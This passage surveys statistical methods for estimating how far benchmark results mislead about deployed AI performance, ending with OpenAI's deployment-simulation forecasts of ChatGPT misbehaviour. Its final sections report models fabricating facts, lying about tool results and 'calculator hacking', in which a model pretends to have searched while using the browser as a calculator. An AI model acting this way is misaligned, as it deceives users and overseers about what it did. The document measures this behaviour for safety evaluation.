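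Kawano and colleagues took their benchmark data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 9,324 questions in 34 task types from five benchmarks. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft model, on each task type from a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and repeated the sampling 100 times. All the answers were on record, so they could compare every estimate with the true accuracy. They tried three kinds of prediction: the answers of an older mathematics model, the answers of a small older general model, and the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

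| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Share of earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| GREG | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on labels | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same with taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

PPI with a weak prediction did worse than ignoring the prediction. Sharing information between domains did little by itself. A Fay–Herriot model with no features, which pulls every task type's estimate towards a common mean, only reduced the error from 8.2 to 8.0. Most of the improvement came from good predictions, especially when they were used as a domain-level feature. The two older models predicted individual answers about equally well, but the general model's averages were a much better guide to which task types were hard.

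Every method's 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, so smoothing narrowed the intervals without making them less reliable.

To study deployed traffic, Kawano and colleagues used 68,371 responses from PRISM, which users had rated from 1 to 100. They treated the data as the traffic of one service that sends conversations to 21 language models. Pairing each model with each of three conversation types gave 63 domains, with about 108 sampled ratings each. Estimates from the sampled ratings alone had a typical error of 2.5 points. GREG, which also uses an LLM judge's scores and facts about each response such as its length, reduced the error to 2.1, and smoothing reduced it to 1.5. Interval coverage was between 94% and 96% for every method. In the quarter of domains with the least precise data, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7.

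One of those facts was whether the user had picked the response over the others. Users rated the responses they picked 81.7 on average, compared with 54.1 for the rest. A service that shows only one answer at a time lacks this information, so its gain would probably be smaller. With the judge alone, smoothing reduced the error only to 2.3, or to 1.9 with the taxonomy.

### Choosing a method without knowing the truth

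In practice, evaluators don't have the true values that would show which method works best. They can instead divide the labelled cases into five parts, fit each method on four of them and compare its estimates with the plain average of the fifth. But that average is imprecise because it uses only a fifth of the labels. For PRISM, the average is off by roughly 2.5 × √5 = 5.6 points, so a method with a true error of 1.5 points would appear to be off by √(1.5² + 5.6²), or 5.8.

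Kawano and colleagues propose a validation score that estimates and subtracts this noise. The score also corrects for an error that all five parts share. If the whole sample happens to contain too many satisfied users, each part tends to overstate satisfaction, and a method that copies the sample looks better than it is.

In 100 repetitions on PRISM, the new score reported an error for the chosen method that averaged 1.07 times the true error. Without the corrections, the reported error was 4 times the true error. Splitting the budget into two independent samples, one to fit the methods and one to check them, gave 2.6 times the true error with equal halves and 3.5 times with an 80/20 split. But the new score didn't lead to better choices. The methods it selected had a true error of 1.54 points, compared with 1.53 for the uncorrected score and 1.56 for equal halves. Its more accurate error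 estimate instead helps evaluators judge how far to trust the result and whether they need more labels.

The score cannot do this for an uncovered domain because computing it requires labels from that domain. The smoothing model can still produce an estimate from the domain's features, but Kawano and colleagues do not establish when such an estimate is reliable.

### Hiding a whole language

Held-out tests can help answer this. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) ran one with user groups defined by language. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each. The problems require the same reasoning in every language, so differences in accuracy come from the language, not the difficulty of the mathematics.

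They then fitted a regression with random effects, a relative of the Fay–Herriot model, to predict whether an AI model solves a problem. The predictors are the AI model's size, whether it reasons step by step before answering, how many web pages exist in the language, and how much the language's grammar differs from English grammar. A domain here is one AI model in one language. For each language in turn, they removed all its results, refitted the regression and predicted the missing accuracies.

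The predictions for a single model in the hidden language were off by 5.98 points, 39% less than a simple average would have been. The average accuracy of all the models in a language was easier to predict, with an error of 3.2 points. With results from 10 templates in the hidden language, the two errors fell to 4.19 and 2.38 points.

The regression's largest error was for Apertus-70B, an open multilingual model, which solved 23% of the English problems when the regression predicted 75%. Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than predicted. The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in particular languages. So the features show which languages are hard in general, but not which model will fail in a given language, which is what someone about to deploy a single model needs to know. Even a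 handful of labels would probably have exposed Apertus-70B's 52-point shortfall.

This test is favourable in that the tasks were the same in every language, whereas real user groups also ask for different things. Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that the effects may differ outside school mathematics.

Sometimes it is enough to know which domains are worst, for instance when deciding where to spend a small grading budget. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, had a second model predict which of a classifier's answers were wrong, and ranked domains by the share of answers predicted to be right. They used tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 product categories. Language models predicted the ranking better than measures of how much the text differed between domains. The rankings were more reliable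 when the domains' true accuracies were far apart and when the second model predicted errors where the classifier made them. When accuracy is similar across domains, the ranking is therefore less reliable, but a wrong ranking also matters less.

### Labels that come from complaints

In the examples so far, people graded a random sample. In many deployed systems, they instead grade conversations that users complained about or a filter flagged. Kawano and colleagues imitated this on PRISM by sampling user-picked responses at 0.54 times the rate of user-rejected ones. When they calculated the estimates as if the sample were random, the estimates stayed too low as the number of labels grew, and the intervals contained the true value less and less often.

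Suppose users picked 40% of the responses. With the average ratings given above, the true mean is 0.4 × 81.7 + 0.6 × 54.1 = 65.1. In the biased sample, picked responses make up only (0.4 × 0.54) / (0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6), or about 26%, so the sample's mean tends towards 61.4 however large the sample gets. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, 100 labels give an interval of about ±5.9, which is wide enough to include 65.1. With 10,000 labels, the error is still 3.7 points, but the interval narrows to 60.8 to 62.0 and no longer includes the true mean.

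PPI does not solve this. The judge's scores for the responses users had picked and for the others differed by only about 5 points, while the users' ratings differed by about 28. Correcting with the judge's scores would reduce the bias in this example only from 3.7 points to about 3.1.

If evaluators know each response's chance of selection, they can correct the estimate by reweighting, which here means counting a picked response 1/0.54 = 1.85 times as much as a rejected one. That is why Kawano and colleagues recommend probability samples, where every case has a known chance above zero of being graded. Nobody knows how likely an unhappy customer is to complain, and evaluators can't work it out from the complaints alone, so a small random sample of ordinary conversations would be more useful than thousands more complaints.

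Biased labels can also distort predictions for uncovered domains. If the bank grades mainly complaints in every measured domain, the regression is fitted to success rates that are too low, so its prediction for mortgages is too low as well. A held-out test would not detect this, because the held-out labels have the same bias.

### Widening intervals to allow for past bias

Organisations often keep only summary results from earlier evaluations, such as a predicted rate and a realised rate with their standard errors. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026), a paper from Meta, uses such summaries to correct a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one people care about. A benchmark-based prediction is a proxy for the success rate in deployment, and its bias, the proxy minus the true value,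 is the evaluation bias.

The method assumes that the biases of different domains are draws from one normal distribution with mean ρ and standard deviation γ (this γ is not the Fay–Herriot weight). Suppose four past domains had measured biases of 15, 5, 11 and 9 points, each with a standard error of 2.

1. The estimate of ρ is their mean, 10 points.
2. The average squared distance from the mean is (25 + 25 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 13. Sampling error accounts for 2² = 4 of this, which leaves γ² = 9 and γ = 3.
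3. A benchmark of 100 items now predicts 80% for a new domain, with a standard error of 4 points. Subtracting the usual bias gives 70%.
4. The new standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the 95% interval is 70 ± 9.8.

Without the adjustment, the interval would have been 80 ± 7.8, which excludes 70. Increasing the benchmark to 10,000 items would narrow the adjusted interval only to ±5.9, because γ does not shrink as the number of items grows.

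Four domains are too few for much confidence in ρ and γ. Dividing by 3 in the second step, the usual correction for a small sample, would have made γ about 3.7. When there are few domains, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which means drawing many new sets of domains at random from the old ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating ρ and γ for each set to see how much the result varies.

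They tested the method by hiding one past domain at a time. In one test, they estimated the share of toxic reader comments at each of 25 publications, using a text classifier as the proxy. The classifier's interval overlapped the interval from human labels in 64% of publications without the adjustment and in 96% with it. The adjustment also widened the classifier's intervals, from an average of 0.5 times the width of the human-label intervals to 1.3 times. In the other test, the proxy was a model's forecast of the long-term effect in a set of controlled experiments. The adjustment raised the overlap rate from 68% to 100% and the relative width from 1.2 to 2.9.

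Overlap is a weaker result than coverage. An adjusted interval of 60–80% overlaps a directly measured one of 79–91% but excludes the direct estimate of 85%. Two correct and independent 95% intervals of similar width would overlap about 99% of the time, so a 96% overlap rate does not show that the adjusted intervals are correct 96% of the time. The unadjusted intervals clearly failed, but the adjusted ones failed to overlap in only one of 25 publications, which is also consistent with good intervals.

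Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues checked coverage in simulations, where the truth is known. When the relation between the proxy and the outcome varied across domains, the coverage of unadjusted PPI fell as samples grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate. The adjustment kept coverage more stable and worked better with 25 domains than with 5. But the cut-off that caused the variation always had its central value in the new domain, so the simulations did not test a new domain with an unusual cut-off.

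Past bias is a fair guide to bias in a new domain if the new domain could have been one of the old ones. If a company has run the same version of its assistant for 20 shops, without picking those where it worked well, the bias at the next shop is probably within the range of the previous 20. Even then, a 95% interval is right 95% of the time only on average over domains. If one client in 20 is a hospital, the interval can be wrong for every hospital and still reach that average. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues say that the method cannot correct for a drastic change that makes the proxy relate to the outcome in a way not seen in any past domain.

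They also propose a version that weights past domains by similarity, based on the type of domain or how recent it is. Evaluators have to choose what counts as similar, and that choice matters a great deal in the legal-drafting example. The unweighted method would average the measured biases of 12 and 9 points and predict a bias of 10.5. The average squared distance from that mean is 2.25, less than the 9 expected from sampling error, so the formula sets γ to zero and does not widen the interval. The bootstrap would not help much, since every resample of these two domains also gives a γ of zero. Least squares gave about 20 points because it used the developer's judgement that legal drafting is more sensitive to unclear instructions, which cannot be inferred from the past biases alone.

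## Predicting scores on benchmarks that have not been run

The developer of the legal-drafting agent can't check its estimate until lawyers have used the agent. But researchers can run a held-out test of an estimation method right away by hiding an existing benchmark's scores and predicting them from other information. The hidden benchmark stands in for the uncovered domain, and the predicted score minus the actual score stands in for the evaluation bias. Benchmark scores are easier to predict than performance in deployment because a benchmark has fixed tasks and a fixed grader, so a method that fails this test would probably fail in deployment too.

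### Forecasting from a description

For a new domain, evaluators may have only a description of the work. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores can be predicted from such a description. They compiled EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. Each result comes with a description of the task, data, metric and prompting that leaves out the dataset's name and any results. A forecaster reads the description and predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the mean absolute error on the 1,523 results from 2025, which appeared after GPT-5's training data ended.

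| Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|
| The average of all scores, for every task | 23.0 |
| Nearest neighbours by text similarity | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.8 |

If the errors were normally distributed around zero, a mean absolute error of 14.8 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 18.5 points and a 95% interval of ±36 points. For a forecast of 60%, that interval would run from 24% to 96%. People also find the task hard. Seven doctoral students were off by an average of 19.6 points over 140 forecasts, compared with 21.7 points for the plain average on the same forecasts.

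The nearest-neighbour method is similarity weighting in a simple form. It converts each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and predicts a score from those of the closest descriptions. This improves on the plain average by only 1.8 points. (The comparison slightly favours the average, which Park and colleagues calculated from the same scores it had to predict.)

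Descriptions can be similar in topic but differ in what determines the score. Two medical quizzes might have identical descriptions except that one offers 2 answers and the other 20, so that guessing gives 50% on the first and 5% on the second. When Park and colleagues changed only the number of options in 50 descriptions, the language model's forecasts fell in every case as the options increased, by 15.6 points on average. They did not check whether real scores would fall by as much. Such a change barely affects a text-similarity score. The nuclear index c_k is better in this respect because it compares how strongly two systems depend on the same uncertain data.

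Text similarity may not be equally poor at predicting evaluation bias, which is different from difficulty. EvalCast can't settle this because it contains scores but no deployment outcomes. Anyone who wants to weight domains by the similarity of their descriptions should first test that weighting on measured biases.

GPT-5 might have recalled some results instead of predicting them. An audit found that it could identify about 70% of the source papers when it could search the web freely, so Park and colleagues gave it a restricted search tool. Memory probably doesn't explain most of its success, though. Without search, its error was 15.1 points on datasets that the reporting paper had introduced and 14.7 on established ones. On 79 results collected immediately after publication, the error was 15.0.

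Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In 34, the forecaster had stayed too close to the score for random guessing, and in 32 it had underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps. If a task has five steps that must all be right, and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time. Drafting a contract probably depends on getting several steps right more than answering a quiz question does.

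The forecasts were better for comparing tasks. When two parts of a dataset were tested in the same paper with the same model, metric and prompting method, GPT-5 usually picked the easier one. This could help a developer decide which domains without benchmarks to test first, but not estimate how many failures to expect there.

### Filling gaps in a table of scores

A task description also leaves out how the system does on other tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the cells in this table have a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the others by assuming that a few hidden abilities explain most of the differences between models. It first converts percentages to log-odds and standardises each benchmark's scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.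 It then predicts the standardised score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

x = μ + r_m + c_b + u_m1 · v_b1 + u_m2 · v_b2

Here μ is the overall mean, r_m is how far the model's average lies above μ, and c_b is how far the benchmark's average lies above μ. The two u values are the model's hidden abilities, and the two v values are how much the benchmark depends on each ability, much like the sensitivities in the legal-drafting example. The program finds the u and v values that minimise the squared errors on the known scores plus a penalty for large values. The penalty does the same job as the prior in least-squares adjustment.

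Suppose a model is on average 0.5 standard deviations better than the others and has abilities of 0.4 and −0.6, and a benchmark depends on each ability with a strength of 0.5. Standardising makes μ and c_b zero, so the prediction is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.6) = 0.4 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean. If that mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 1 in log-odds, the predicted score is about 60%.

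Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two abilities because two gave the smallest error on hidden scores. The first is general capability. The second contrasts long-context and coding tests with web research by agents and competition mathematics. They also found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table that have no gaps, but this is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. One block has 13 benchmarks and 6 models, so five factors would explain all of its variation.

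With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.63 points. That is far below EvalCast's mean error of 14.8, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a few very large errors raise a mean much more than a median. The method also ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly on a benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart, though in many of these pairs only one of the two scores was hidden.

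Some of the reported errors are too low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data on older models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But they counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the reported median is the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors. The same problem affects their result that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest to within 3.93 points. They also chose those five benchmarks using the same table they tested them on.

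They also removed parts of the data to see which ones mattered. Predictions got worse when they removed the benchmarks whose scores correlated most strongly with the target's, or some of the target benchmark's own scores. Removing all other benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference. As in EvalCast, a shared topic is a poor guide to which results are related, and a record of how the same systems did on both tasks is more useful.

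A benchmark that nobody has run has no such record. It has no mean, standard deviation or v values, so BenchPress can predict missing cells only in a column that already has some scores. It could help with a domain where other systems are already in use. If the bank had measured five assistants on its own requests, their success rates would form a column, and the method could predict the sixth assistant's rate from its benchmark scores. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least eight scores per benchmark.

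The hidden scores were also all scores that someone chose to publish, so errors may be larger for the combinations of model and benchmark that developers avoided. The published scores come from different test software, and the choice of software can change a score by more than 5 points. BenchPress predicts roughly what a developer would report, which may differ from the result of a careful repeat of the test.

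Other models make predictions for single questions. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, list 35 mathematical abilities and record which of them each question requires. For each required ability, they subtract the question's difficulty from the AI model's level and multiply the difference by how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network turns the results into a probability of a correct answer. They fitted this to 41 AI models, and its AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. This means that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 77% to 86% of the time.

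AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every probability were 20 points too high, the AUC would not change, but the predicted benchmark score would be 20 points too high.

### Correct ranks with wrong scores

The same gap between order and level appears when researchers rank whole systems. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether agents could skip some of the tasks in eight agent benchmarks. A regression predicted an agent's full score from its results on part of the same benchmark, which is easier than predicting its score on a benchmark it has not been run on. Ndzomga held out agents from the regression's training data in several ways, such as leaving out all agents that shared a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The table shows the results from the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark.

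| Hidden agents | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One at a time, all with the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Each new agent, predicted from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true scores. If agents' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.90 corresponds to a typical error of 6.3 points, and an R² of 0.54 corresponds to a typical error of 13.6 points.

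The lowest R² comes from random splits, which involve no systematic change of scaffold or period. Seven of the benchmarks had only 13 to 38 agents, so a random fifth is three to eight agents, and R² is erratic in such small groups. Small samples therefore probably explain part of the fall to 0.54. The 0.65 for a new scaffold is more relevant to deployment, where the software around the model often differs from the software used in the test. On one benchmark, Online Mind2Web, a change of scaffold made R² negative, meaning the predictions were worse than predicting the average score for every agent. The rank correlation still stayed above 0.90.

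For example, suppose five agents have true scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and a method predicts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The rank correlation is 1, yet every prediction has a bias of +20 points, and R² is 1 − 400/200 = −1. Subtracting 20 points from every prediction would make them all correct, but we can't tell from the ranks whether to subtract 20 points or 5.

Ndzomga argues that rankings are more defensible than scores because unrepresentative tasks and faulty graders distort scores but preserve their order if they shift or stretch all scores alike. This is a good argument when a buyer is choosing between agents, but a ranking doesn't help the bank decide how many staff it needs for failed requests.

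Ranks can still put bounds on the bias if someone has measured the systems ranked just above and below the new one. Suppose the bank knows that two older assistants resolve 62% and 71% of its requests, and benchmarks place a new assistant between them. If the order carries over, the new assistant resolves between 62% and 71%. A benchmark prediction of 80% would then have a bias of between +9 and +18 points.

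However, the order may not carry over. Ndzomga's rank correlations compare part of a benchmark with the whole benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If the correlation were close to 0.32, the bank would have little reason to expect the new assistant to rank between the other two.

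### Accuracy on the line

A straight-line relation would be more useful than a ranking because it includes the level. Researchers who test models on unfamiliar data have repeatedly relied on such a relation, which they call "accuracy on the line". Models that do better on data like their training data generally do better on shifted data too. Suppose several image classifiers fall on the line

shifted accuracy = 1.1 × standard accuracy − 20

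A new classifier that scores 80% on the standard test should then score 68% on the shifted data, a bias of +12 points, and one that scores 90% should score 79%, a bias of +11 points. As with BenchPress, someone must first measure several systems on the shifted data to estimate the slope of 1.1 and the intercept of −20.

According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), this pattern encouraged an assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. The article describes a paper in which Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues challenge that assumption, because models can learn spurious correlations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. For instance, a 2019 study found that a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after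 diagnosis.

Suppose one model relies on the tubes and gets 95% on the hospital's own test images, while another relies on the lungs and gets 90%. In a clinic where no patient has a tube yet, the first might fall to 60% and the second only to 88%. The model with the higher test score would then do worse in the clinic, although a line fitted to other datasets would have predicted that it would do better.

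Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with accuracy on the line is unsuitable for testing whether models resist spurious correlations, because models can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted data. The researchers call such a benchmark misspecified, and they found that many of the image datasets they examined in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, were misspecified. They also found that spurious correlations matter for text, using a dataset of 2 million comments from news sites.

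Stanford HAI reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and not to average over datasets, since an average can hide datasets where the relation does not hold. This advice is for testing robustness. A line that fits several systems in the bank's own domain is still good evidence about a similar system there, though not about one at another bank, where the misleading cues may be different.

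If a benchmark has so few tasks that luck decides most of the scores, those scores will not correlate with anything, so a lack of correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, either.

### Public and private leaderboards

Competitions often publish scores on one part of a test and keep another part private until the end. The public score then serves as a prediction of the private score. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Teams improved the agent's planning in one track and its execution of a given plan in the other. The public part had 11 scenarios, and the private part had 11 new ones with unfamiliar types of equipment.

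| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean private score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Average bias | +11.3 | +1.4 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the ranking carried over fairly well, although the average score changed. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the ranking carried over no better than chance. The leader fell from 73 to 45, while two teams rose from 45 to 64. Individual systems can therefore have large errors even when the average bias is near zero.

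Patel and colleagues' data are too weak to support their inference that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. A success rate of 55% on 11 scenarios has a standard error of 15 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 21 points. A drop of 27 points is therefore unremarkable, especially for a leader whose top place was probably due partly to luck. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by some of the same researchers, gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to +0.45 for the execution correlation and treats the result as only suggestive. The planning bias is also uncertain. All 20 teams faced the same scenarios, so adding teams would not show whether the 11 private ones happened to be harder.

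Luck also explains why high public scores tend to fall. *KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a competition with 66 teams, 65% of which scored lower on the private part than on the public part. The correlation between a team's public score and its change from public to private score was −0.39. Chance alone can produce this correlation. If public and private scores have equal variance and correlate at 0.7, the expected correlation between the public score and the change is −√((1 − 0.7)/2), which is also −0.39.

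Choosing a system by its public score can therefore mean passing over a better one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the entry with the best public score, 0.856, had a private score of 0.832. The entry with the best private score, 0.860, ranked in the middle by public score.

Public scores can also be a very reliable guide to how models rank. On *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of language models in Greek, the correlation between public and private scores is above 0.98 in every subject area. But the correlation could be this high even if the two scores always differed by ten points.

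A private test set also becomes less informative as people use it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that, by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Developers can learn a little about the tasks from each reported score and keep the changes that raised it. Even if they learn nothing, selecting the best score introduces bias. If 10,000 systems each had a true success rate of 50% and independent results, the best would score about 69% on 100 tasks by luck, a bias of +19 points.

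## ChatGPT releases: predicted and realised misbehaviour rates

A hidden benchmark only stands in for deployment. OpenAI has compared forecasts with real use in a study of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often new models would misbehave and then measured how often they did. (This Williams is not the one who wrote the TSURFER manual.) Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

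1. Draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an AI grader check each answer for misbehaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real answers.

The forecast minus the realised rate is the evaluation bias, and here a negative bias is the dangerous kind.

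The data consist of about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine are mostly forms of deception, such as making up a tool's results.

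OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, its own employees, Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other companies build products on the models. The deployment domain is therefore ordinary text conversation in ChatGPT.

### A line from difficult prompts to real rates

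OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 63 of every 100,000 answers in deployment (0.063%).

Williams and colleagues turned these scores into a rival forecast by measuring how they had related to real rates in the past. For each category, they fitted

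log(realised rate) = α · log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then applied the line to GPT-5.4. This is a direct attempt to carry a measured evaluation bias forward. If α is 1, the test overstates the real rate by the same factor for every model. The table shows two of the nine categories for which OpenAI has difficult prompts, with realised rates per 100,000 answers.

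| | Non-violent crime, test | Non-violent crime, realised | Sexual content, test | Sexual content, realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 31.0 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 23.6 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 13.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Forecast for GPT-5.4 from the line | | 0.7 | | 53.9 |

For non-violent crime, the fitted α is about 0.8. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers add half a failure to every count. This gives GPT-5.4 a score of about 0.15%, about one-fiftieth of the lowest earlier score. The fitted line has no data near that score, and its forecast is 16 times too low.

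For sexual content, α is about −1, because the earlier models that did worse on the test happened to do better in use. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so the line predicts that the real rate will fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2. The change in test score alone would have predicted the right direction.

Three points are too few to estimate a slope and an intercept when the scores and rates also vary for other reasons. Reusing GPT-5.2's real rates would have improved on the line's predictions for these nine categories by nearly as much as deployment simulation did.

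An update can also change scores on difficult tests without a matching change in behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, describes a test in which simulated users steer long conversations towards self-harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in trials with real users and says it will investigate the disparity.

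### The simulation against the line

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation gave the better rate estimate in six of the nine categories. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. To test the average difference in scores, they flipped the signs of the nine category differences in all 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. The simulation's average advantage was at least as large as the observed one in 24 of these, so p = 24/512 = 0.0469. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the two categories in the table and extremism, where none of the three earlier models had failed any difficult prompts.

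The p-value was 0.135 for the forecasts that the team registered on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The p-value for these was 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in the estimates from the line, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.0469. They say this last result should not count as confirmatory.

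A simpler task is to predict whether a rate will go up or down, which can be done by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in a category with difficult prompts. The simulation's predicted direction was correct in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts' was correct in 7 (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from difficult prompts were in extremism, where the failure rate on those prompts was always zero and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. When smaller changes are also counted, the scores are 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts.

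### The simulation against no change

The harder baseline to beat is the assumption that each rate will stay the same. The simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study does not support the claim that simulation forecasts better (p = 0.6567).

A few common kinds of misbehaviour decide this average. Rates are per 100,000 answers:

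| | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Realised, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would more than triple, which a developer would want to know before a release. Its predictions for the other two misbehaviours were badly wrong. Excluding only fabricated facts would make the average favour the simulation.

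Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, this comparison puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, because it is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Also, nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into.

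The logarithms of the predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs, covering 20 categories in each of three releases. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the realised rates, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

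OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 15 per 100,000 would mean a real rate of around 10 or 22 per 100,000. The paper also reports that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Calculator hacking means that a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers believe that an automated audit of simulated answers would have caught it before that release. Even so, their worst forecast was for its rate in GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the realised rate was 35.2. The bias was therefore −33.5 per 100,000, an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction. Chance can't explain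 the gap, because at the realised rate even 100,000 simulated answers would have contained about 35 cases.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own deployment. The forecast had used messages from GPT-5.2's. Calling the rate in the second simulation "own", the error splits into two factors:

forecast / realised = (forecast / own) × (own / realised)

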